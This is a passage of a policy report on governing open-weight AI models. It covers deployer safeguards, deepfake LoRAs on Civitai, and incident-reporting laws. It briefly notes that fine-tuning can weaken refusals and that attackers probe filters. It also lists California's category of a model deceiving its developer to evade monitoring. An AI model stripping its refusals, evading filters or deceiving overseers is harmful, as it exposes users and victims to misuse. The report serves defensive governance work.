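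Once the retailer fine-tunes the model, the developer's signature no longer matches. The retailer can sign its own version and have the server check that signature whenever it loads the model.

The retailer can send the model the same 500 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. If the original answers 10 of them and the fine-tuned version answers 60, training on the customer conversations has weakened its refusals. The retailer could then change the training data, return to the original model or rely more on filters. It should also test ordinary requests, to check that the model still answers questions about products such as kitchen knives.

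A perfect score wouldn't prove that the model is safe. If it answers none of the 500 requests, its true failure rate on similar requests could be as high as about 0.6% (3 divided by 500, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). Attackers also look for requests that work rather than choosing them at random.

The retailer's knowledge of its own business helps it filter requests. A furniture shop's chatbot has no reason to write to a bank's customers, so the retailer can block such requests, along with almost anything else that isn't about furniture, deliveries or refunds.

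Even a good filter will mostly flag harmless messages. Suppose customers send 10,000 messages a day, and 20 of them are attempts at misuse. A filter that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag 18 attempts and about 100 ordinary messages, so about 85% of the flagged messages are harmless. The chatbot should reply to a flagged message with a polite offer to help with an order, and the retailer shouldn't suspend anyone over a single flag.

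A second filter can check the model's answers. If it missed 20% of the misuse that got past the first filter, 2% of attempts would succeed. The real figure would probably be higher, because wording that gets past one filter may also get past the other.

The answer filter should also check links. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* summarises 90 days of Microsoft data on attacks against AI systems in its Azure cloud. Malicious links that arrived through the output of models and tools made up 52% of the attack activity, attempts to bypass safeguards 16%, abuse of tools 12% and abuse of identities or credentials 10%. The data covers Azure customers of all kinds, so a retailer's figures could be quite different. A retailer can easily defend against bad links by having the filter remove every link that doesn't lead to its own site.

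Mike Yeh, a Microsoft vice-president, thinks an AI agent should by default have the least access it needs for its task, as Aryan (2026) reports in *AI agents must be given limited access to network*. The retailer's chatbot needs to see only the orders of the customer it is talking to. The order system should enforce this limit by checking who has logged in. If the limit exists only in the chatbot's instructions, someone who gets the model to ignore them can read other people's orders.

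The same applies to money. Suppose the payment system allows the chatbot to refund up to £40 per order and sends larger refunds to an employee. Someone who fools the chatbot can then steal at most £40 per order. Microsoft warns against relying too heavily on human review, partly because the AI system often decides when to ask for it. Here the payment system triggers the review, so a manipulated chatbot can't skip it.

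Accounts let the retailer connect conversations that look harmless on their own. One customer who claims a £40 refund for a missing cushion is probably telling the truth, but if six accounts with the same delivery address make that claim in a week, somebody should look into it. Visitors without an account could still ask about opening hours and products, but not use any tools.

To investigate, the retailer needs logs of the conversations, the tools the chatbot used, the filters' decisions and the model version. The version matters because, as Help Net Security points out, investigators who don't know a model's lineage can't tell whether a fault came from the model, its parent or the fine-tuning. The logs also contain addresses and complaints that customers expect the retailer to protect, so it should restrict access to the logs and delete them after a fixed period.

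Complaints can reveal problems that the filters missed. People who aren't customers should also be able to complain, since the victim of a scam message may never have bought anything from the company. An employee who receives a serious complaint needs the authority to suspend an account the same day, or to switch off the refund tool for everyone while the company investigates. Suspended customers need a way to appeal, because filters flag many innocent messages.

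All of this work is ongoing. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching for new versions of the model, changes to the repository it came from, new misuse techniques and newly reported flaws, which attackers may also read about. Retraining a model can take too long when a new attack appears, so they advise keeping filters, access restrictions and request limits that a company can change quickly.

### Whether small deployers can do this

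A retailer with 300 employees may have one security specialist, or none. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many companies adopt open-weight models without addressing the risks. The number of exposed companies is likely to grow. In a Capgemini survey cited in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year.

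A company that saves money by switching to open-weight models could use some of it to pay for safeguards. Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. A small company with a modest AI bill would save far less, but its cost of setting up filters and logs would not be proportionally lower.

Smaller organisations may also be unable to afford the hardware. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether they could analyse such an attack without an expensive server. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", apparently meaning NVIDIA's small desktop AI computers. Even if that's correct, somebody has to set up the computers and check the model before an attack.

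A small company can reduce the work by letting its chatbot do less. If the retailer leaves out refunds and order lookups, it no longer needs most of the tool limits, and anonymous visitors can do little harm. It could also pay an inference provider to run the model and its filters, but that would send customers' conversations to another company.

Developers could do much of the remaining work once for everyone. They could sign every file, publish a filter model alongside the weights with the settings they used to test it, and list the tests that a deployer should repeat after fine-tuning. Deployers also need permission to test, but Casper and colleagues found that some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing. They also note that private developers currently have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open models, so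 changing this may take pressure from large customers.

On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free collection of tests and methods for improving a model's safety, developed with Microsoft and other partners. The collection includes the two companies' list of risks, which Artificial Analysis also uses in a public safety ranking of open and closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The ranking covers both harmful and legitimate requests, so a small company can use it to avoid a model that refuses too little or too much.

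IT之家's *助力 AI 管控* reports that Cisco contributed models and tools that check content, personal data and the actions a model tries to take. Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on a monitor that looks for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activity. Anyone who runs open weights can inspect that activity, but customers of a closed model normally can't.

Attackers can download shared filters too and practise until they find wording that gets through, so a retailer should add its own rules about what its chatbot discusses. Attackers can test those rules only by using the chatbot.

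Hubs such as Hugging Face could help companies choose a model by showing on each model's page whether the file has a valid signature from the original developer, and by pointing to a filter that works with the model. A company without a security specialist may never look for a signature or a filter, but it will probably see the page it downloads the model from.

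## Sexual deepfakes from open image models: one harm followed through the whole chain

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images that show a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. People have been making them with open-weight image models since about 2022, so companies and lawmakers have had longer to respond to this misuse than to AI-assisted hacking. Almost every actor in the chain from training data to victim has tried to limit the harm, and researchers have measured some of the results. The same models can produce child sexual abuse images, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for generating them.

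Image models turn a written description into a picture. Two well-known open-weight families are Stable Diffusion, from 2022, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Many people who modify these models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights to load alongside them. The resulting file, also called a LoRA, can enable the model to reproduce an art style, a cartoon character or a real person's face. A LoRA costs little to make, which helps both illustrators and harassers.

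Srikumar and colleagues used intimate images as an example of how the actors could divide the work, from developers who screen their training data to social networks that limit the spread of the images.

### Cleaning the training data

Many image models were trained on LAION-5B and related datasets, huge collections of links to captioned pictures on the web. In 2023 researchers found child sexual abuse images among the pictures. LAION, the organisation behind the datasets, took them offline, cleaned them and re-released them, as Wagner and Cetinic recount in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

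Removing the images was right, because every copy of such an image harms the child again. But it probably did little to prevent later misuse, because cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reported that one of those models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

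Wagner and Cetinic also point out that people who make LoRAs train them on their own small collections of pictures, which they mostly don't disclose. A model developer has no influence over these collections, even if it filters its own data perfectly.

The material someone needs to make a sexual deepfake of an adult is much easier to find than the biology papers that Deep Ignorance filtered out. Hawkins and colleagues expect stronger filtering of sexual images to have a limited effect, because people can fine-tune the model on their own computers.

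### How the Oxford study counted deepfake models

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted models rather than images. Their study had three parts:

1. They collected information on every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, the most active site for sharing open image models. Nearly all of these models were meant to produce realistic pictures of a real person, whose name was usually in the title.
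2. They took 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, left out those with few downloads, and labelled each one by hand from its name and description.
3. They compared the sites' rules with what they had found, and looked at how easily someone could make such a model.

They did not run any of the models, because that would have meant creating deepfakes themselves.

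| What they counted, up to December 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai | 34,439 |
| Downloads of those models | 14,908,183 |
| Accounts that had uploaded them | 2,804 |
| Uploads by the busiest account | 975 |
| Deepfake models in the hand-labelled sample from Civitai | 1,884 of 10,191 |
| Deepfake models in the hand-labelled sample from Hugging Face | 197 of 5,158 |
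| Share of the hand-labelled deepfake models that depicted women | 96% |

The first figure depends on uploaders tagging their models accurately, but other evidence supports it. Wagner and Cetinic independently collected Civitai's data at about the same time and found that roughly 15% of its 221,304 LoRAs and similar files, or about 33,000, copied a particular person's likeness.

The 14.9 million downloads are harder to interpret. One person may download hundreds of models, and one model can make any number of images, so the total is not a count of offenders or victims. Some people may not have wanted sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but these tags probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid sexual tags.

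The people depicted weren't all famous. One of them had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

The study also suggests that a developer's release of a new model can affect the supply of deepfake models. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44.3% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were deepfake models.

### Civitai's rules and the payment companies

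When Hawkins and colleagues examined Civitai's rules, the site prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. Civitai mainly checked the sample pictures on a model's page. An uploader could therefore offer a model of an actress with sample pictures that showed her fully dressed, and people who downloaded it could use it to make sexual images of her.

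Civitai was much stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and removing about 5 to 10 models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for realistic pictures of minors. Their search by name and tag could easily have missed a disguised model, but the contrast suggests that Civitai could keep models out when it looked for them.

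Users could also commission models and pictures through a feature called Bounties. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025. It confirmed 323 deepfake requests, of which 289 were for deepfakes of women and 24 were openly sexual. According to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*, 86% of the deepfake requests involved LoRAs, so one payment could produce a file that many people would reuse.

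On some of these requests, Civitai displayed a notice saying that it allowed only work-safe images of real people and explaining how those people could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake requests but only 58% of the sexual ones. In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some such requests on the site when they wrote their paper.

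Payment companies achieved more. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that their pressure led Civitai in 2025 to ban several kinds of extreme content, stop users from earning money with content that showed real people, and make that content harder to find. Civitai still lost its card processor and had to pause card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

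Civitai banned all models of real people the same month. It cited pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It then deleted at least 50,000 models. If uploads had continued at the December rate, the site would have had about 46,000 "Celebrity" models by then, so the deletions probably covered most of them.

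Some of the activity moved elsewhere. 404 Media found more than 5,000 copies of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of what Civitai had removed. The copies had generic names, so nobody could recognise them from their pages. The reporter identified them from Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models and their hashes, which Hugging Face could also have used. Other users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site, which restricted depictions of real celebrities in July 2025, also because of payment processors.

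A tenth is a minimum, since it covers only what one reporter found on one site. The ban also couldn't remove copies from people's own computers. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one Hugging Face user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. Civitai's own enforcement also remained patchy. Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that deepfake requests and responses were still available there.

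Even so, this is the clearest measurable effect in the chain. Civitai had about 3 million registered users in late 2024, and someone looking for a model of a particular actress could no longer rely on finding it there. That probably deterred some casual users, though nobody has measured whether people made fewer deepfakes as a result.

Payment companies can act quickly because they don't have to prove in court that a site broke the law. For the same reason, they can push a site to remove lawful material, and its users have little say in the decision. Payment companies have much less influence over volunteers who share files for free.

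### Nudify apps, app stores and social networks

A "nudify" app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The user doesn't need to download a model or know how one works, because the app's maker normally runs the model. As the deployer, the maker can see every photograph users upload, but this doesn't help the victim when the business depends on accepting those photographs.

The EU's ban on these apps took effect on 2 December 2026. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One day is too short to judge a ban, although the operators had known the date since July.

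General image editors can cause the same harm. Researchers who investigated Hugging Face found that most of its models would generate non-consensual deepfakes, according to *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026).

An app store can remove an app for all its customers at once. It can't remove a website, but a search engine can make one harder to find. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that app stores are often the main way people reach nudify apps. If so, removing them there could make a considerable difference. So far, the Commission has only asked questions. On the day the ban began, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed and reduced the risk from these apps.

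Social networks can remove an image or make it harder to find. In 2024, X blocked some searches for Taylor Swift's name after deepfakes of her went viral. This may have slowed the spread, but it did not remove copies people had already saved.

X later had the same problem with its own chatbot, Grok. *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that after Grok gained new picture-editing features in late December 2025, users created and shared large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls directly on X. This happened even though Grok ran as a hosted service and the company could see both the requests and the posts.

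EU investigations began almost immediately. By early February, French prosecutors had raided X's offices and 37 American state attorneys general had taken action. According to UA.News, Grok allowed such images only briefly. Nobody could have stopped them so quickly if they had come from a downloaded model such as Flux.

### What a watermark can do

A watermark in a picture is a pattern that software can detect but people normally can't see. A company can also put a label in the file's metadata, the information stored with the picture. Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

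On a hosted service, the company's server makes the picture and adds the watermark before sending it, so the customer never receives an unmarked copy. The customer can try to remove the watermark by cropping or otherwise altering the picture, but a well-designed watermark survives some changes.

Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave that step out. A developer might instead try to train the model to mark every picture it makes. Srikumar and colleagues note that these marks are hard to preserve in open models because people often modify the models. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs could require watermarks in the models they host, but acknowledge that local users may be able to remove the watermarks.

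A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a picture is real. A watermark that survives may lead investigators to a company with account records. Civitai's image data can be more specific, because it includes the model and LoRA used to make a picture. But careful offenders are the least likely to leave such information in place.

Watermarks also do less against sexual deepfakes than against political ones. If a fake video shows a minister announcing a war, proof that it is fake removes most of the harm. But a woman whose colleagues are passing around a fake nude of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake.

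### Whom the laws bind

The table shows the main laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish the images; platforms that carry users' posts | No publishing intimate images without consent, including fakes; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | In force since May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
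| EU ban on nudification apps | Providers of AI systems; deployers who use them for this purpose | No offering or using AI systems for non-consensual intimate images or child abuse images | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| UK offence on AI tools for child abuse images | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies such a tool | Up to five years in prison | Part of the Crime and Policing legislation passed in 2026 |
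| UK ban on tools for sexual deepfakes | People who make or supply such tools | No supplying tools designed to make these images | Passed, but awaiting implementation in June 2026 |

The UK offence on child abuse tools reaches furthest down the chain because it covers possession. The police could use it against someone who keeps such a model on their own computer and never publishes a picture, though they would first have to find the model. British governments often bring an Act into force in stages, so the two UK measures may start on different dates.

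American law acts later in the chain. The Take It Down Act doesn't require anything of a developer that publishes an image model, or of someone who makes a LoRA but never posts an image. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act's removal duty, and its chairman has put a list of companies on notice by letter. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue if it became law. ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* observes that American and British regulators focus on images people have already posted, while the EU ban applies earlier, to the systems that make them.

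Under the EU ban, a provider may not offer a system intended for making such images. Nor may it offer one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them if the system lacks reasonable safeguards, such as cleaned data, refusal training or filters. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires these safeguards to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification".

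A developer that publishes a well-protected image model would therefore probably not be liable when someone else retrains it to produce deepfakes. Under the regulation, a provider's duties also depend on how much control it keeps. A company that runs its system through a website may have to monitor and report misuse, while one that releases its system as open source is expected to make the corrections that are reasonable for that kind of release. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued during the negotiations that open-source providers who take proper precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse.

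This is fair to developers, but it shifts attention to the people who make LoRAs, who are often anonymous. A LoRA also may not count as an AI system, since it can't run without a base model. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, could settle this.

Another gap is that the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal activity. If a teenager at home makes a fake nude of a classmate, criminal law would have to cover it instead.

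The ban on intimate images protects only people who are identifiable, for example by their face or name. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, thinks this limit makes it considerably harder for victims to get protection.

Developers face an unusual problem in complying with the ban on child abuse images, because testing whether a model can produce them may itself be a crime. The EU regulation allows such testing where national law provides a defence.

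Enforcement may be slow at first. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but a regulator has to impose them. Fifteen months after the deadline for appointing regulators, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not done so, and eleven countries had made only temporary appointments. Victims can also go to court, which should help when they know who runs the app.

### Why victims often know before anyone upstream

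Whether a sexual image of an adult is misuse depends on consent, and often only the person shown knows whether they consented. When other users questioned the ethics of making a deepfake requested on Civitai, the requester replied that the pictures showed their wife. The other users could not check this, and the wife, if she existed, had no way to confirm her consent or object.

The developer of the base model doesn't normally see the picture. A hub might notice an actress's name in a model's title, but it won't recognise a schoolteacher's name, and a file called "test" doesn't identify anyone. A social network sees the picture but may take it for lawful pornography until someone complains. The victim, or a friend, recognises the face immediately.

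The network can then remove the picture, and the victim doesn't have to trace the model. But the developer and the hub usually learn nothing from the complaint, and the person who made the picture can make another.

A platform that sees a child abuse image can act at once, because consent is not in question. But Hawkins and colleagues point out that people usually share these images in more restricted settings. A child may also not be able to report them. Platforms can find known images by comparing uploads with a list of hashes, but a newly generated image won't be on the list.

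### Why biology and hacking may be different

A sexual deepfake shows the victim's face, so the image itself is evidence of the misuse. Someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack produces private notes, and nobody has a reason to complain until the attack happens. A system that relies on victims' reports would therefore respond far too late.

Hacking is somewhere in between, because the victim may notice the break-in but usually can't tell which model helped with it, or whether any did. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could see what they had done, but OpenAI had to explain that the agents were its own. A careful intruder may also go unnoticed for months.

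Deepfakes are also common enough that researchers could count tens of thousands of models, see where Civitai's rules failed and check what happened after the rules changed. Nobody could responsibly improve safeguards against biological weapons this way, because it would mean waiting for thousands of attempts.

Pressure from payment companies may not work against other kinds of misuse either. It worked on Civitai because the site needed income from many paying users. A criminal group can share a hacking model privately, and a state laboratory doesn't need to take card payments.

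Some better defences exist against misuse in biology and hacking. Developers can filter biological data out of training sets, DNA suppliers can screen orders, and software makers can fix flaws. The target of a deepfake has no comparable defence, because she can't change her face or withdraw every photograph of it.

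## Reporting misuse: who must tell whom, and what the recipient can still do

When a social network removes a sexual deepfake, the developer of the image model usually isn't told. News of fraud or hacking also tends to stay with whoever noticed it, unless they choose to pass it on or the law requires them to. Several laws now require reports of serious AI incidents. Most put the duty on developers, but it isn't obvious who counts as a model's developer once other people have modified it.

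### When an adapter becomes a provider

The EU AI Act gives most duties for general-purpose models to the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explained that uploading a model to a public hub places it on the market, even if the developer charges nothing and is based outside the EU, so Moonshot and Z.ai can be providers. The hub that stores the file is not a provider. The model must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a derivative for fun may fall outside these rules.

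The Act doesn't specify when an adapter becomes the provider of a modified model. The Commission's general test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk, for example to public health or security, that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. As a practical guide, the Commission treats an adapter as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

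If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single calculations on numbers), an adapter would become a provider after using more than a third of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP. Adapters often don't know the original figure. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

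Making a model more dangerous takes far less computing than a third of what its original training used. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, the attempt to restore the missing biology knowledge used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, and computing grows roughly in proportion to text. The attack would have needed about 600 times as much text to reach a third. Those models were too small for the EU rules to apply, but the same attack on a model trained on more text would use an even smaller share.

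The Commission chose a high threshold partly because it thinks the original provider can't foresee how a modification that large will change the risk. But a developer can't foresee the effect of every small modification either, and an adapter who strips a model's refusals may change its risk considerably. The general test leaves some room to treat that adapter as a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less, because it says adapters become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third mark. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and it may change its approach.

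A company can also become a provider without training a model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. A small company that overlooks this exclusion in the licence could take on duties for a model it knows little about.

### What remains of the open-source exemption

The Act exempts some open-source developers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

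The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, though the developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models trained with less compute. Developers of the strongest open-weight models therefore have the same duties as developers of comparable closed ones. They must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission expects them to keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is on the market and in use, even though they may not see most of that use.

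Below that level, the exemption depends on the licence. The Commission rules out licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users, but it accepts proportionate safety restrictions based on objective criteria. There are arguments for and against exempting GLM-5.3, whose licence includes a security review for the largest companies. Developers may also check the identity of people who want to download a model, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, so they can use the kind of gating that Hugging Face already offers without losing the exemption.

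The duty to report serious incidents applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. If a fraudster uses an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, the model's developer probably has no duty under these rules to report the fraud, even if the developer hears about it.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice gives more precise deadlines, which appear in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A provider that signs the code sends its first report to the EU's AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, within:

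- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The period begins when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the model and the events that led to the incident, as far as the provider knows them. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reports that the Commission has published a standard form.

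Developers of open-weight models have trouble learning of incidents because they have no records of copies that run elsewhere. The code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Each signatory must also tell adapters, deployers and users how to contact the signatory or the authorities. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that, because open models are hard to monitor, the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

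Developers still have an incentive to be hard to reach, because they will then learn of fewer incidents and have fewer to report. A signatory that neglected its reporting channels would be breaking its commitments, but providers that have not signed can choose a different way to comply and argue to the Commission that it is adequate. In any case, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties for systemic-risk models.

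### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
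2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the second kind is likely to cover misuse of an open-weight model. Nobody needs unauthorised access to weights that are already public, and the fourth kind concerns a model that deceives its own developer. A wave of bank fraud or deepfakes would not normally qualify. Under the EU code, by contrast, a signatory whose model had systemic risk might have to report a sexual deepfake that infringed someone's fundamental rights.

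New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version covered incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A smaller developer could publish an equally capable model and have no duty to report under this law.

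China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, is guidance written by a national standards committee. Tse and colleagues report that it asks model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. They mention no deadline or recipient for incident reports. They also call the framework version 2.0 in one place while citing version 3.0, so their summary is weak evidence of what the latest text contains. Other Chinese laws may require reports of some incidents.

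| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Provider of the model | Serious incident | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system; deployer | Serious incident | National authority; a deployer tells the provider first | 2 to 15 days for providers, once the rules apply |
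| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger | 15 days; 24 hours in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | California's definition | New York State | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| China's framework 3.0 | No reporting duty that Tse and colleagues describe | None described | None described | None described |

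*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty in force on providers to report serious AI incidents in the non-EU countries it covered. Some countries use older channels instead. South Korea's general AI law has no reporting channel, so the only route is through voluntary guidelines for financial companies. India sends some reports through its system for cybersecurity incidents.

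### Whether the duties fall on those who see least

For open-weight models, these laws mostly put the reporting duty on the developer, which sees the least after release. None of the AI incident duties in the table applies to a hub that stores models. An inference provider that serves someone else's model probably isn't the model's provider under EU law, because the developer placed it on the market first. An inference provider such as Fireworks may see a suspicious pattern in millions of requests and may have no duty under these laws to tell anyone.

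Deployers of high-risk systems are the main exception. They must monitor the system, keep the logs they control, and report serious incidents to its provider and then to the national authority. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk based on its use, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), keeps reports about these systems separate from reports about general-purpose models. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Even after the rules apply, most customer chatbots and email tools probably won't count as high-risk.

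Lawmakers had some good reasons to start with developers. Only a few developers make advanced models, the authorities know who they are, and each can use reports from many places to improve its next model. Requiring every deployer to report would affect thousands of small companies, and many of their reports would be useless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that in other fields, reporting is usually compulsory for businesses and optional for users and the public. It recommends collecting reports from both developers and downstream users.

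Requiring large inference providers to report misuse might be a reasonable compromise. There are few of them, and unlike the developer, they see the requests. Lawmakers would have to limit the duty to serious misuse that a provider has discovered, because a general duty to search would push providers to retain more of their users' private prompts. A reporting duty on providers would also not cover models that people run themselves.

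The laws also cover few near misses, where someone stops the misuse before it causes harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on actual harm, while California's includes some dangerous events that have not yet caused harm. A deployer that catches an attacker early may have the best evidence of how the attack works but no duty to share it.

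### Voluntary reports

Because the laws leave so much out, most useful reports about open-weight models will be voluntary. People still need to notice problems. In one study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

In its draft guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises organisations to set up a formal process for dealing promptly with concerns from staff, contractors and the public, and to protect and reward people who report problems. Organisations should also decide in advance which kinds of misuse they will report, put verified cases into a common format and share them with incident databases and other developers. In its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed adding a practice on learning from failures. Organisations would study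 misuse that escaped detection, work out why safeguards failed and share the lessons along the supply chain.

Finding out where to send a report is often hard. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by developers, cybersecurity organisations and incident databases. Many researchers they spoke to didn't know some of these channels existed. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Most asked for the model's name but not for other details developers need, such as the model's version, how the person reporting the problem accessed it and where that person was.

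Longpre and colleagues distinguish an incident, an event that has caused harm or broken a rule, from a flaw, a weakness that makes such an event possible. An incident may be over by the time anyone reports it, but a flaw in an open-weight model remains in every copy.

FLARE-AI introduces a free reporting tool of the same name, designed after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The tool asks a few questions, then shows only the fields that apply. Only six are compulsory. Users can send the finished report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, or download it and choose who sees it. For open-weight models this is a clear improvement over separate forms, because a flaw in one model may affect a hub, several inference providers and hundreds of deployers. The tool still depends on those organisations accepting the reports and acting on them.

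### A deployer's report

In the invented case of the bank notice, suppose the company behind the email tool the fraudster uses notices that a new customer has uploaded 40,000 addresses and is asking people to confirm their bank details. The link in the message leads to a website that doesn't belong to the bank. The company suspends the customer after the tool has sent 1,200 messages.

The tool runs on a derivative model that somebody fine-tuned on business letters. The company suspects that the fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, so it sends the customer's most explicit request to the original model and the derivative 20 times each. The original refuses 18 times and the derivative three times.

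None of the AI reporting duties described above is likely to apply, because the company isn't the model's provider, the tool isn't high-risk, and the fraud isn't a catastrophe. Laws on fraud or data protection might still require the company to tell someone. If it reports the fraud voluntarily, its report could look like this.

| Part | What the company writes | Why recipients need it |
|---|---|---|
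| Event | Times of the requests and the 1,200 messages | An inference provider can look for related requests |
| Model | Name, version and file hash of the derivative; its declared parent; the original model | Others can check whether they have the same file |
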